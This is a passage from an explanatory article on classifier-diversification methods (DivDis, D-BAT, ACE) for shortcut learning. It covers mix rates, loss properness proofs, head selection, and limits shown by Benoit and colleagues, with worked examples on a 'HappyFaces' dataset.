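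As remedies, Benoit and colleagues suggest either combining the two losses in proportions based on an estimate of the mix rate or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. The second is difficult for anyone who doesn't yet know the shortcut, because they can't tell which images are conflicting.

### How ACE chooses where the heads should disagree

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) asks the heads to disagree on only some of the unlabelled images. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, such as 10%, and ACE trains the heads to disagree on that share of the images, choosing the ones on which they already come closest to disagreeing. Daniels and colleagues train it as follows:

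1. Run both heads on a batch of unlabelled images.
2. For each image, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely it is that head 1 answers "happy" and head 2 "not happy". Do the same for the opposite combination.
3. Rank the images by each of these two numbers, and take the top k from each ranking.
4. Give the chosen images the answers of that combination as labels. Labels that come from a model's own predictions are called pseudo-labels.
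5. Compute each head's cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-labels, add it to the loss on a batch of source images, and change the weights of the backbone and both heads to lower the sum.
6. Repeat with a new batch and a new ranking. After each pass through the data, raise k, until it reaches the value that matches the lower bound.

For N images and a lower bound b, the final k is N × b/2, because each combination gets half of the N × b images. The loss on the unlabelled images is the average over the k images chosen for "happy, not happy" plus the average over the k images chosen for "not happy, happy".

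For example, suppose early in training head 1 gives a smiling face marked SAD a 40% chance of being "happy", and head 2 gives it 60%. The probability of "not happy, happy" is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a smiling face marked HAPPY, to which both heads give a 99% chance of being "happy", the same probability is 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01. ACE therefore ranks the conflicting face far higher. If ACE selects this face, the pseudo-labels move head 1 towards "not happy" and head 2 towards "happy", so a small difference between the heads grows into confident, opposite predictions.

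ACE depends on this small difference. Two heads with different random starting weights are rarely identical, but if both have learned the word thoroughly, the images they classify least confidently might be blurred or badly lit faces instead of conflicting ones. A gradual increase in k reduces this risk, because ACE starts with only the images at the top of each ranking and adds others after the heads have begun to separate. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE with and without the gradual increase. It helped substantially when the lower bound was 50% and the mix rate was low, but only modestly when the lower bound was 10%.

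Another reason to use pseudo-labels, according to Daniels and colleagues, is that they reward the heads for being certain, which tends to move the boundary between labels into regions with few examples. If human concepts such as "smiling" correspond to well-separated clusters, this makes a head more likely to learn one concept than a mixture of two. The DivDis loss does not reward certainty. Pseudo-labels also let ACE train both heads at once, which Pagliardini and colleagues found unstable for D-BAT.

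### ACE on the same 100 faces

With a lower bound of 10%, ACE chooses five faces for each combination from the set with 10 conflicting faces. A word head and an expression head disagree on exactly these 10 faces. On the five smiling faces marked SAD, the word head predicts "not happy" and the expression head predicts "happy"; on the other five, the predictions are reversed. Every pseudo-label matches the head's existing prediction, so the loss is zero if the heads assign those labels a probability of 1.

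With a lower bound of 50%, ACE must select 25 faces for each combination. Only five can be conflicting, and the other 20 are matching faces on which one head has to give a wrong answer. If both heads predict with 99% confidence, each matching face adds about 4.6 to the total loss, and the average over the 25 faces is 3.7.

The next table shows how the losses treat the correct pair at other mix rates, assuming the two kinds of conflicting face are equally common. The last two columns count the matching faces that ACE wrongly chooses, out of 10 choices when the lower bound is 10% and 50 when it is 50%.

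| Conflicting faces out of 100 | Mutual information (DivDis) | Faces on which D-BAT penalises the pair | Wrong choices, ACE with bound 10% | Wrong choices, ACE with bound 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.13 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low bound never penalises the correct pair in this table, but it also allows pairs of heads that are only partly separated. If 50 faces are conflicting and the bound is 10%, a second head could follow the word on 40 of them and the expression on only 10, and still have a loss of zero. A higher bound rules out more of these pairs, as long as it doesn't exceed the true mix rate.

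Setting a bound for each combination is also a problem when one kind of conflict is rare. In CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 10%, blond men make up only 0.2% of the portraits, but an overall bound of 10% would make ACE look for 5%. Daniels and colleagues therefore have a second version of the loss, which ranks both combinations together and takes the highest entries from either. It did better than the original on the unbalanced datasets but worse on the balanced ones.

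The drawback of the single ranking is that it gives zero loss to an incorrect pair of heads as well as to the correct pair. In the incorrect pair, one head requires both cues and the other requires either one. They disagree on all 10 conflicting faces, but always in the same direction. The original version penalises this pair because it also requires five disagreements in the other direction.

### What the proofs establish

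Daniels and colleagues express the difference between the methods in terms of proper scoring. In their use of the term, a loss is proper if the correct set of classifiers has the lowest value that any set can have. For two features that match completely in the source data, they prove when this holds:

| Loss | Condition for the correct pair to have the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| DivDis | The two features are independent in the unlabelled data |
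| D-BAT | Every unlabelled image is conflicting |
| ACE | Each combination's lower bound is no higher than its true share of the unlabelled data |

Each proof relies on the fact that the loss on unlabelled data can't be negative, so the correct pair is certain to have the lowest loss if its loss is zero. Mutual information is zero only if the answers are independent. D-BAT's loss is zero only if the models disagree on every image. ACE's loss is zero if the correct heads disagree on all the chosen images, which is possible as long as there are at least k conflicting images of each kind.

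For DivDis, independence determines the mix rate. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of images for which each feature indicates "happy", it has to be

r* = p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂

The two features are independent at a mix rate of 50% whenever either feature is evenly balanced. In CelebA-CC, the shares of blond people and of women change with the mix rate, and the two features become independent at a mix rate of about 75%. The claim that DivDis needs half of the images to be conflicting is therefore only a rule of thumb for balanced data.

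Training with a proper loss can still produce the wrong pair of heads. The standard training loss is also proper in this sense, but two word heads minimise it just as well as the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues therefore describe the property as necessary but not sufficient. A proper loss does not push training away from the correct pair, but gradient descent may still not find it.

The ACE proof also treats the unlabelled images as one complete set, while training uses batches of 64. When the mix rate and the bound are both 10%, the original version takes three images for each combination from a batch. A batch contains 3.2 conflicting images of each kind on average, but about 37% of the time it contains fewer than three of a given kind, and ACE must then choose some matching images. A bound somewhat below the true mix rate would make this happen less often.

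### Six datasets at five mix rates

To test these predictions, Daniels and colleagues trained ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and standard networks on six datasets with complete correlation. Three were simple and balanced: points in a plane, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles. The others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a set of sentence pairs in which contradictions always contained a negation word. They used unlabelled data with mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, ran each configuration three times, and measured how much accuracy on both features improved over standard training.

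The results mostly match the proofs. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, and its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. ACE with a bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. DivDis got its best results at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, but ACE with the 50% bound beat both at those rates. On balanced data, those rates satisfy the conditions for DivDis and D-BAT, so the mix rate alone can't explain ACE's advantage. The reward for confident answers may explain part of it.

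D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues think this is because several of the datasets have no clearly simpler feature. In the plane, for instance, neither coordinate is easier to learn, so standard training tends to produce a diagonal boundary that mixes them. D-BAT's first model then represents neither feature, and a second model that disagrees with it may not represent one either.

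However, the ranking of methods depends on the score. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis was more accurate on the intended feature than on the shortcut, so averaging accuracy over both features understates its value to someone who wants only the intended one. On worst-group accuracy, ACE with a bound of 50% roughly matched or beat every other method across the mix rates on the three more realistic datasets, even where the bound was too high. The proofs alone are therefore not enough to choose a bound for worst-group accuracy.

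Some details of the comparison may have favoured ACE. Daniels and colleagues chose the weight of each disagreement loss without target labels, by minimising the combined loss on held-out source and target images with the disagreement term weighted at 1. They acknowledge that this procedure suits ACE better than the other methods, particularly D-BAT, whose best weight probably depends on the mix rate. They mostly chose the weights at mix rates near 50% and reused them at the other rates. They also trained each of D-BAT's two networks with half the batch size and half as many passes through the data.

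The comparison also comes from ACE's developers, who have a commercial connection to the method. Aligned AI part-funded the work, and the paper describes ACE as "patent pending". Benoit and colleagues confirmed experimentally that DivDis and D-BAT depend on the mix rate, but they did not test ACE, so their results can't confirm its lead.

### Estimating the mix rate without labels

A user of ACE has to choose a lower bound on the mix rate, usually without knowing the true rate. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE with a range of bounds and comparing the loss on held-out images. Because ACE averages its loss over the images it selects, the loss should stay about the same while the bound is below the true mix rate and rise once it is above.

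The 100 faces show why. For heads that have learned the word and the expression and are 99% certain, the average loss per chosen face is 0.02 at a bound of 10%. It rises to 2.3 at 20%, where half of the choices are wrong, and to 3.7 at 50%. The increase is likely to be less sharp in practice, because heads trained with a higher bound will adapt to some of the wrong pseudo-labels.

Daniels and colleagues tried this on their four image datasets, varying both the overall bound and the bound for the rarer combination. The loss indicated the mix rate very strongly on the joined images, and moderately strongly on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. To choose a bound, they took the highest one whose loss was within roughly the lowest fifth of the values.

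They call this threshold ad hoc because they chose it after looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracy. Another dataset or network might need a different threshold, and a user without labels would have no direct way to find out. The procedure also requires many training runs.

For a fixed bound, the same held-out loss is useful for deciding when to stop training, because it correlated almost perfectly with ACE's test accuracy on both features. The loss on held-out source images alone was misleading for ACE, because a lower source loss tended to go with a higher test error. For DivDis, source loss and test error were almost unrelated.

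### Scores on HappyFaces

When Aligned AI announced HappyFaces, it compared DivDis with its own unpublished method, called "extrapolate", and a variant tuned for low mix rates. The best results it reported were:

- 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%
- an average of 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%

A method can largely separate the word from the expression when only one unlabelled face in ten is conflicting. The average score is about 61% of the way from 0.75, the score of two identical heads, to a perfect score.

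The company also noted that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, which is outside the range the average covers. The average therefore puts DivDis at a disadvantage, and someone who already has a balanced set of unlabelled images can't tell from these scores which method to use. The scores also aren't for the published form of ACE, since Daniels and colleagues did not include HappyFaces among their six datasets.

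## How is the head that uses the intended feature chosen?

After training on HappyFaces, one head may classify by the word and another by the expression, but neither the source labels nor the disagreement loss shows which head uses the intended feature. D-BAT's first model usually relies on the simpler feature, but Pagliardini and colleagues stress that complex features are not better in general, so the order of training doesn't show which model to choose either.

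Choosing the head therefore requires extra information, which the developers sometimes already have. Suppose they know that the word HAPPY may appear on a non-smiling face but that SAD never appears on a smiling one. Then the face is not smiling in any image where the heads disagree, so the expression head is the one that answers "not happy" on those images. Daniels and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in a task about detecting tampered measurements, where the two features could conflict in only one direction. Without such knowledge, someone has to label images or inspect the heads.

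### Labelling the images on which the heads disagree

Lee and colleagues usually choose a head by active querying, which selects the images that a person will label. For each unlabelled target image x, they add up the differences between the heads' predictions:

score(x) = Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, over all pairs of heads

A person labels the few images with the highest scores, and the method keeps the head that gets most of them right.

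For example, the text head might give a smiling face marked SAD a 2% probability of being "happy", while the expression head gives it 97%, a difference of 0.95. On a smiling face marked HAPPY, the heads might give 98% and 97%, a difference of 0.01. The person is therefore asked to label the face marked SAD. If they label it "happy", the expression head was right. With two possible labels, exactly one of two disagreeing heads is right, so one correct label is enough to choose between them.

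That label doesn't prove that the winning head uses the expression. Suppose the head competing with the text head outputs "happy" whenever the face is smiling or the text is HAPPY. It also wins on a smiling face marked SAD, but it misclassifies every non-smiling face marked HAPPY. Active querying is unlikely to reveal this error, because it selects images on which the heads disagree, and both heads classify those faces as "happy".

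Real heads also make mistakes. If the expression head is right on 80% of the images on which the heads disagree, using one label selects it 80% of the time. Using the majority of five labels selects it 94% of the time if the head's errors are independent. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most of their experiments.

The same idea works for ready-made models that were not trained to disagree. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) use agreement and disagreement among such models to decide which images to label. After each label, they update the probability that each model is the best. On 26 model-selection tasks, their method reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

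### Labelling random images

At a mix rate of 10%, the text and the expression conflict in one image in ten. Labeling any other image doesn't help choose between a text head and an expression head, because both classify it correctly. With random labeling, it takes ten labels on average to find a conflicting image, and 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

If the images are chosen at random, people can label them before training starts, because the selection doesn't depend on the heads. The labels also give an unbiased estimate of each head's accuracy on the target data. Active selection would bias this estimate, because the text head would get every chosen conflicting face wrong even though it classifies about 90% of all target images correctly.

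Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many random labels are necessary. For N heads, let Δ be the difference in target error between the best head and the next best, and let δ be the acceptable probability of choosing wrongly. It is enough to label

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

images. For a perfect expression head and a text head, Δ equals the mix rate. The table compares the bound for δ = 5% with the number of labels that gives a 95% chance of including a conflicting image.

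| Mix rate | Labels for a 95% chance of a conflicting image | Labels according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 36 |
| 25% | 11 | 141 |
| 10% | 29 | 877 |

The bound is much higher because it also covers imperfect heads that make errors on different images. It grows slowly with the number of heads, so choosing among 64 heads takes only 1.8 times as many labels as choosing between two. The bound is very large when Δ is small, but choosing the wrong head then lowers accuracy only slightly.

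### How many labels did DivDis need?

On images that join a digit to a vehicle, Lee and colleagues needed only one actively chosen label to find the better head, compared with about 32 randomly chosen labels. The better head classified about 75% of the vehicles correctly. If the other head used the digit, it classified about half of them correctly, and the bound would have required 141 labels.

They then compared DivDis with two other uses of target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, giving each method between 4 and 128 labelled target images. One added labelled conflicting images to the source data and used standard training. The other, last-layer retraining, refitted the output layer of a standard network on a labelled set balanced across groups. DivDis with 4 labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than either of the others with 128. Last-layer retraining was much more label-efficient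 than standard training, but DivDis was more label-efficient than both, even with randomly chosen labels.

DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it had also trained on unlabelled target images. This training had already separated the heads, so the labels were needed only to choose between two trained classifiers. The rival methods had to use their labels to learn to ignore the shortcut. However, the rivals were given conflicting or balanced images, which a developer can select only by knowing what the shortcut is. The experiment is good evidence that a few labels are enough once a good head exists, but DivDis also requires collecting suitable unlabelled images.

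### Inspecting heat maps

A heat map can sometimes identify the right head without target labels. Grad-CAM, a common technique, highlights the image regions that contributed most to a network's prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to a random source image that joined a digit to a vehicle. Both heads predicted the same label, but one relied on the digit's half of the image and the other on the vehicle's half. Anyone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can use the heat maps to pick the right head. Six more images gave equally clear results. Lee and colleagues suggest that a program could make the comparison on datasets such as COCO, which record where each object is.

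These images are an easy case for heat maps because each feature has its own half. A heat map shows which region a head uses, but not which property of that region. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. In one of the CelebA-CC sets, the intended feature is a slightly open mouth and the shortcut is lipstick, so heat maps for both heads might highlight the lips.

### Asking a person about the task

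Aligned AI would ask a person one question, such as whether a smiling face marked SAD is "happy". The answer is more widely useful than the label of an unusual image normally is, because it also shows how to classify later images in which the word and the expression conflict. Aligned AI considers this a more efficient use of the person's time than asking about each unfamiliar image.

The person may also want to know how the two classifications differ. Aligned AI gives another example, a tank detector that had learned to use the brightness of its training pictures and therefore missed tanks in darker pictures. The company's method found a second explanation of the labels, and the company suggests looking at the unlabelled images on which the two explanations conflict most. Several such images would probably make the role of brightness easier to notice than just one.

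### Can source accuracy guide the tuning?

Tuning, which is separate from choosing a head, means choosing the settings of the training process, such as the weight of the disagreement loss or the number of passes through the data. With poor settings, training may not produce a good head. Choosing a head can take only a few target labels, but a developer who uses many target labels for tuning loses much of that benefit.

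Lee and colleagues argue that labelled source data are enough to tune DivDis. They trained it on the original Waterbirds with many combinations of the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Settings that gave high accuracy on held-out source images also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on target images, and the pattern was similar on CelebA.

Daniels and colleagues expect this relationship not to hold under complete correlation, because a head that uses only the shortcut can then have perfect source accuracy. The original Waterbirds doesn't test that case, since a classifier that used only the background would lose about five points of source accuracy.

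Their measurements on five datasets with complete correlation support this objection. Source loss predicted test error well only for D-BAT, probably because weighting disagreement too heavily makes D-BAT's second model misclassify source images, which raises the source loss. A similar effect could explain part of Lee and colleagues' result, since they varied both weights by a factor of 1,000 and extreme values may reduce accuracy on both source and target images. Under complete correlation, source accuracy can therefore reveal when extreme weights have damaged a classifier, but not which feature an undamaged classifier uses.

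Daniels and colleagues instead use the combined loss on held-out source and target images, which needs no target labels. This worked well for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it worked well only when the mix rate suited the method. On the original Waterbirds, it led to extremely poor D-BAT models, so they used source accuracy for D-BAT there.

DivDis seems less sensitive to tuning than some single-classifier methods, such as JTT, which gives more weight to training images that an earlier model misclassified. On the original Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when it was tuned for that score, but 62.5% when it was tuned for average accuracy. DivDis dropped only from 85.6% to 81.0%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% with either kind of tuning, while JTT fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. JTT was therefore much better on CelebA for a developer who had group labels for tuning.

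### Which published scores assume a perfect choice?

Some experiments use an oracle, a procedure that always picks the best head because it has access to the answers. The scores in earlier comparisons relied on different kinds of information:

| Experiment | How the researchers chose the head |
|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC | 16 actively chosen target labels |
| Lee and colleagues, four-part images | Best test accuracy for each part |
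| Pagliardini and colleagues, digits and joined images | Labelled validation images with a random shortcut |
| Benoit and colleagues, all comparisons | Oracle |
| Daniels and colleagues, comparisons across mix rates | Oracle that matches heads to features using test labels |

Daniels and colleagues' method needs no target labels for tuning, but their reported scores still depend on such labels to match heads to features. Benoit and colleagues justify their oracle by pointing out that no selection procedure can help if none of the heads uses the intended feature. An oracle makes little difference when one head is clearly better, since a few labels would lead to the same choice. When the heads perform similarly, it can inflate the score by picking whichever one happened to do better on the test images.

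### Keeping all the heads

A user can also keep every head and combine their predictions. A plain average works poorly on conflicting images, because a confident text head and a confident expression head cancel each other out. On the original Waterbirds, Pagliardini and colleagues' better D-BAT model reached 88.7% average accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the average of both models.

Weighting the heads is a compromise between averaging them all and choosing one. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) give each head a weight proportional to e⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of labelled target examples it got wrong. If the text head is wrong about one conflicting face and the expression head is right, their weights become 27% and 73%. After five such faces, they are 0.7% and 99.3%. One mislabelled face doesn't eliminate a head. They tested the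 method mainly on models that predict which chatbot answers people prefer, so it is unclear from the results how well it handles image shortcuts. In a test on artificial data, fine-tuning did better once there were enough labels.

If no labels are available, a classifier can abstain when its heads disagree and pass the image to a person. With perfect text and expression heads, it would classify 90% of the images at a mix rate of 10%, but only half at a mix rate of 50%. All of these classifications would be correct, whichever feature was intended.

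Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether disagreement between D-BAT's models indicates that an image is unfamiliar. They trained pairs of models to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using the other digits as unlabelled data. They then blended a 0 and a 1 in different proportions, some so extreme that the images resembled neither digit. Ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits. D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about the extreme images, though how uncertain they were varied considerably between training runs. The researchers attribute this variation to the many ways two models can differ, since D-BAT doesn't train them specifically to detect unfamiliar images.

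In a second test, they trained groups of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five as unlabelled data. On images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes, ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted label a probability above 90%, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 70%. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%. It had the advantage of training on unlabelled images of other classes, which the ordinary ensembles had not seen. Both tests used unfamiliar images, so they give only indirect evidence about familiar objects with conflicting cues.

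Abstention also depends on what the heads have learned. Two heads that both use the word will agree confidently on a smiling face marked SAD, so the classifier won't abstain. If the disagreement loss has pushed the heads apart on matching images, the classifier will abstain on images it could have classified correctly using either feature.

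## Does making heads disagree guarantee a useful second classifier?

A few target labels can identify the better of two heads, but they do not help if neither head uses the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues argue that disagreement alone does not prevent this. A large neural network can fit the source labels and still label the unlabelled images in almost any way. With two possible labels and 100 unlabelled faces, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, very few of which correspond to a feature that a person would recognise.

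### Classifiers that disagree and are all wrong

A disagreement loss rules out many of these combinations but still allows many bad ones. In their Proposition 2, Benoit and colleagues consider n unlabelled images with two possible labels. They show how to construct 2n − 1 classifiers such that any two agree on at most half the images, and none is right on more than half.

For two images whose true labels are 0 and 0, there are three such classifiers:

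| Classifier | Image 1 | Image 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A and B disagree on both images. C agrees with A only on the second image and with B only on the first. Every pair therefore meets the limit, but none of the classifiers does better than guessing. A and B even have the lowest possible D-BAT agreement loss.

For larger sets, the proof uses a Hadamard code, a list of 2n strings of n zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least n/2 places. Flipping the digits in certain positions turns one string into the true labels. Flipping the same positions in all the other strings leaves the differences between strings unchanged, so each of the others is wrong on at least half of the images. With 64 images, this gives 127 classifiers, of which 126 are right on exactly half and one is always wrong. (Such codes exist only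 for some values of n, including every power of two, so the result does not hold for every number of images.)

DivDis's penalty on unbalanced predictions does not guarantee a useful second classifier. Suppose four images have the true labels 0, 0, 1, 1, and the two heads predict 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0. Each head predicts both labels equally often, so the penalty is zero. The heads' predictions are also independent, so their mutual information is zero. Yet each head is right on only two of the four images.

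Proposition 2 proves that such classifiers exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. Networks tend to learn simple rules, and an arbitrary list of answers is not a simple rule. The success of these methods therefore depends partly on which rules the network tends to learn, which the disagreement loss does not control.

### Preferences from architecture and pretraining

A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the same data. This bias comes partly from the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. A convolutional network, for example, builds its features from small local patterns. The bias also comes from pretraining, which can give a network features for animals and objects before it is trained on the new labels.

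Benoit and colleagues tested whether the heads' answers reflect such preferences. They labelled images with a head's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on further images. High agreement means that this kind of network learns the head's rule consistently. In a two-label task made from CIFAR-10, agreement was 63% when the unlabelled images were given random labels and 83% when they were given correct ones. It was 82% for D-BAT's answers and 81% for DivDis's, so the heads had learned regular patterns.

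Those patterns were mostly not the intended ones. Without pretraining, D-BAT scored 60.1% on the intended labels and DivDis scored 57.3%, where guessing would score 50%. On Waterbirds, pretraining on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis, while the agreement scores fell slightly. Pretraining therefore made the heads' rules much more useful but no easier to learn consistently.

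### Which model works best?

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on two image sets, Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. Office-Home has 65 categories of everyday items in four styles. They used its product pictures and clip art as source data and tested on its ordinary photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home for six of the ten combinations. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are pretraining methods that use unlabeled images.

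| Model and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: standard | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: standard | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
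| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The best model beat the second-best by 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method and image set. No model was best on both sets. With ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 was best on the birds and the vision transformer was best on the household items. DivDis with that transformer scored lower on the birds than standard training did.

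A developer could not have predicted these results from ImageNet accuracy. The MAE model had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those tested but was never the best in these tests. The DINO model ranked third on ImageNet and failed with DivDis on both sets. Scores from standard training on the same bird images did not reliably predict the results either. The MoCo-v2 model had the highest such score of the six but gained almost nothing from D-BAT.

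On Office-Home, the choice of model mattered far more than the disagreement loss. D-BAT added 3.3 points to the best model's score, and DivDis lowered it by 5.2. Office-Home has no known shortcut that matches every label, so a second classifier had less to correct. But on Waterbirds-CC, both methods greatly improved the best model.

### Do more heads help?

If neither of two heads learns the intended feature, a third or fourth might. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best model for each method and image set, increasing the number of classifiers from two to five. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier.

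| Image set and method | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The extra classifiers brought no real gain. On the birds, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models each reached only about 45%, so the second remained the best. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. Benoit and colleagues suspect this is because the loss averages over all pairs of heads. Among 2,016 pairs, two identical heads add very little to the average, so training does little to separate them. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

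Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 20 straight-line classifiers as heads on points in a plane. Together, the heads covered the whole range of lines that fit the source data. This does not contradict Proposition 2, because straight lines allow far fewer combinations of answers. The source points fix the labels in two opposite quarters, so a line that fits them can only turn through 90 degrees about the centre. As it turns, it passes each unlabelled point in the other two quarters once. With 100 unlabelled points, this gives at most 101 combinations of answers, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for a network that can label them in any way. Twenty heads can cover the 90 degrees at intervals of about five degrees.

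Extra heads can also help with images when the network can learn several distinct features, as they did for DivDis on the four-part images. The number of heads matters less when the network's inductive biases steer all of them away from the intended feature.

### The best model depends on the unlabelled data

D-BAT works best when the first model is wrong on every unlabelled image. Different architectures can learn different shortcuts from the same labels, so the same set of unlabelled images may suit one architecture but not another.

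Benoit and colleagues built an extreme case to demonstrate this. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the groups as labels. They also used two other rules for dividing the images, both found by an automatic search. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, readily learns one rule, and ResNet-18 readily learns the other. The source data contained only images on which both rules matched the labels, so each network could be expected to learn the rule that was easier for it to learn.

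The researchers kept the source data fixed and trained D-BAT with two different sets of unlabelled images:

| Unlabelled images | D-BAT with MLP | D-BAT with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong, ResNet's rule wrong on half | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's rule always wrong, MLP's rule wrong on half | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Changing only the unlabelled images reversed the ranking. A vision transformer and ResNet-18 behaved similarly, and accuracy changed gradually as the researchers moved from one set of images to the other.

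The two high scores are weaker evidence of learning the intended classes than they appear. The test images came from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so the first model's rule was wrong on all of them too. A second model that merely reversed this rule on unfamiliar images would score 100%. The experiment is still good evidence that developers need to consider the unlabelled data when choosing an architecture. Benoit and colleagues ran it only with D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

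### Disagreement through an irrelevant feature

Heads can also disagree by using a feature unrelated to both the shortcut and the intended feature. Daniels and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of ACE. It can happen whenever the heads remain accurate on the source data.

For example, suppose nobody in the HappyFaces source data wears glasses, but half of the people in each of the four unlabelled groups do. One head follows the word, and the other does the same but reverses its answer for anyone with glasses. Both fit every source label. On a balanced unlabelled set, they disagree on exactly half of the faces and their answers are independent, so the DivDis loss is zero, as it is for the correct pair. The ACE loss is also zero for any lower bound up to 50%. Yet neither head has learned anything about expressions, and the second identifies them correctly only half the time.

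Whether training finds this rule depends on how easily the network can recognise glasses compared with a smile. If some people in the source data wore glasses, the reversed answers would be wrong on their pictures, and the cross-entropy loss would discourage the rule.

Any visible difference between source and unlabelled images can have the same effect as the glasses, a weakness that Pagliardini and colleagues also acknowledge in D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues raise a similar concern about their task of detecting tampered measurements. The target examples were harder overall, so the heads might disagree even on untampered ones.

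*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same effect to test whether new data have changed in a harmful way. Its classifiers learn to fit the source examples while disagreeing with given labels on a new set. A classifier that disagrees because it detects that the images are unfamiliar is working as intended here, whereas in diversification the same behaviour is a failure.

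Daniels and colleagues suggest addressing this with domain adaptation, which trains models to work on data from a new source. One method penalises differences between a network's features for source images and for target images. This would discourage the network from representing glasses, but they have not tested it with ACE. It would have to be used with the disagreement loss, because Pagliardini and colleagues found that domain adaptation methods alone did no better than standard training when the correlation was complete.

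### Choosing the preferences deliberately

Developers can also choose which kind of feature a network relies on to suit the problem. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one model to rely on shape and another on texture. For the shape model, they reduced each picture to its edges with a standard algorithm, such as Canny edge detection. For the texture model, they used a BagNet, a network that processes small patches and can't use the picture's overall arrangement.

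A Canny model and a BagNet made different mistakes without any disagreement loss. On STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the correlation between which images the two models classified correctly was 0.21. It was 0.52 for two Canny models with different random starts and 0.49 for two BagNets.

Jain and colleagues then used co-training, in which the models learn from each other's answers:

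1. Train each model on the labelled images.
2. Use both models to label the unlabelled images, and keep the most confident answers from each.
3. Train both models further on this combined set.
4. Repeat with a larger share of the unlabelled images.

They tested this on two datasets with a colour shortcut. In the first, they gave each class of the labelled STL-10 images its own tint, which was absent from the unlabelled and test images. The second used celebrity portraits, with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut. The two were completely correlated in the labelled portraits, as in CelebA-CC, but independent in the unlabelled ones. In self-training, each model learns only from its own confident predictions.

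| Image set and model | Labelled images only | With self-training | With co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted STL-10, standard network | 14.0% | 17.6% | not tested |
| Tinted STL-10, BagNet | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% |
| Tinted STL-10, Canny | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| Portraits, standard network | 67.1% | 71.6% | not tested |
| Portraits, BagNet | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |
| Portraits, Canny | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |

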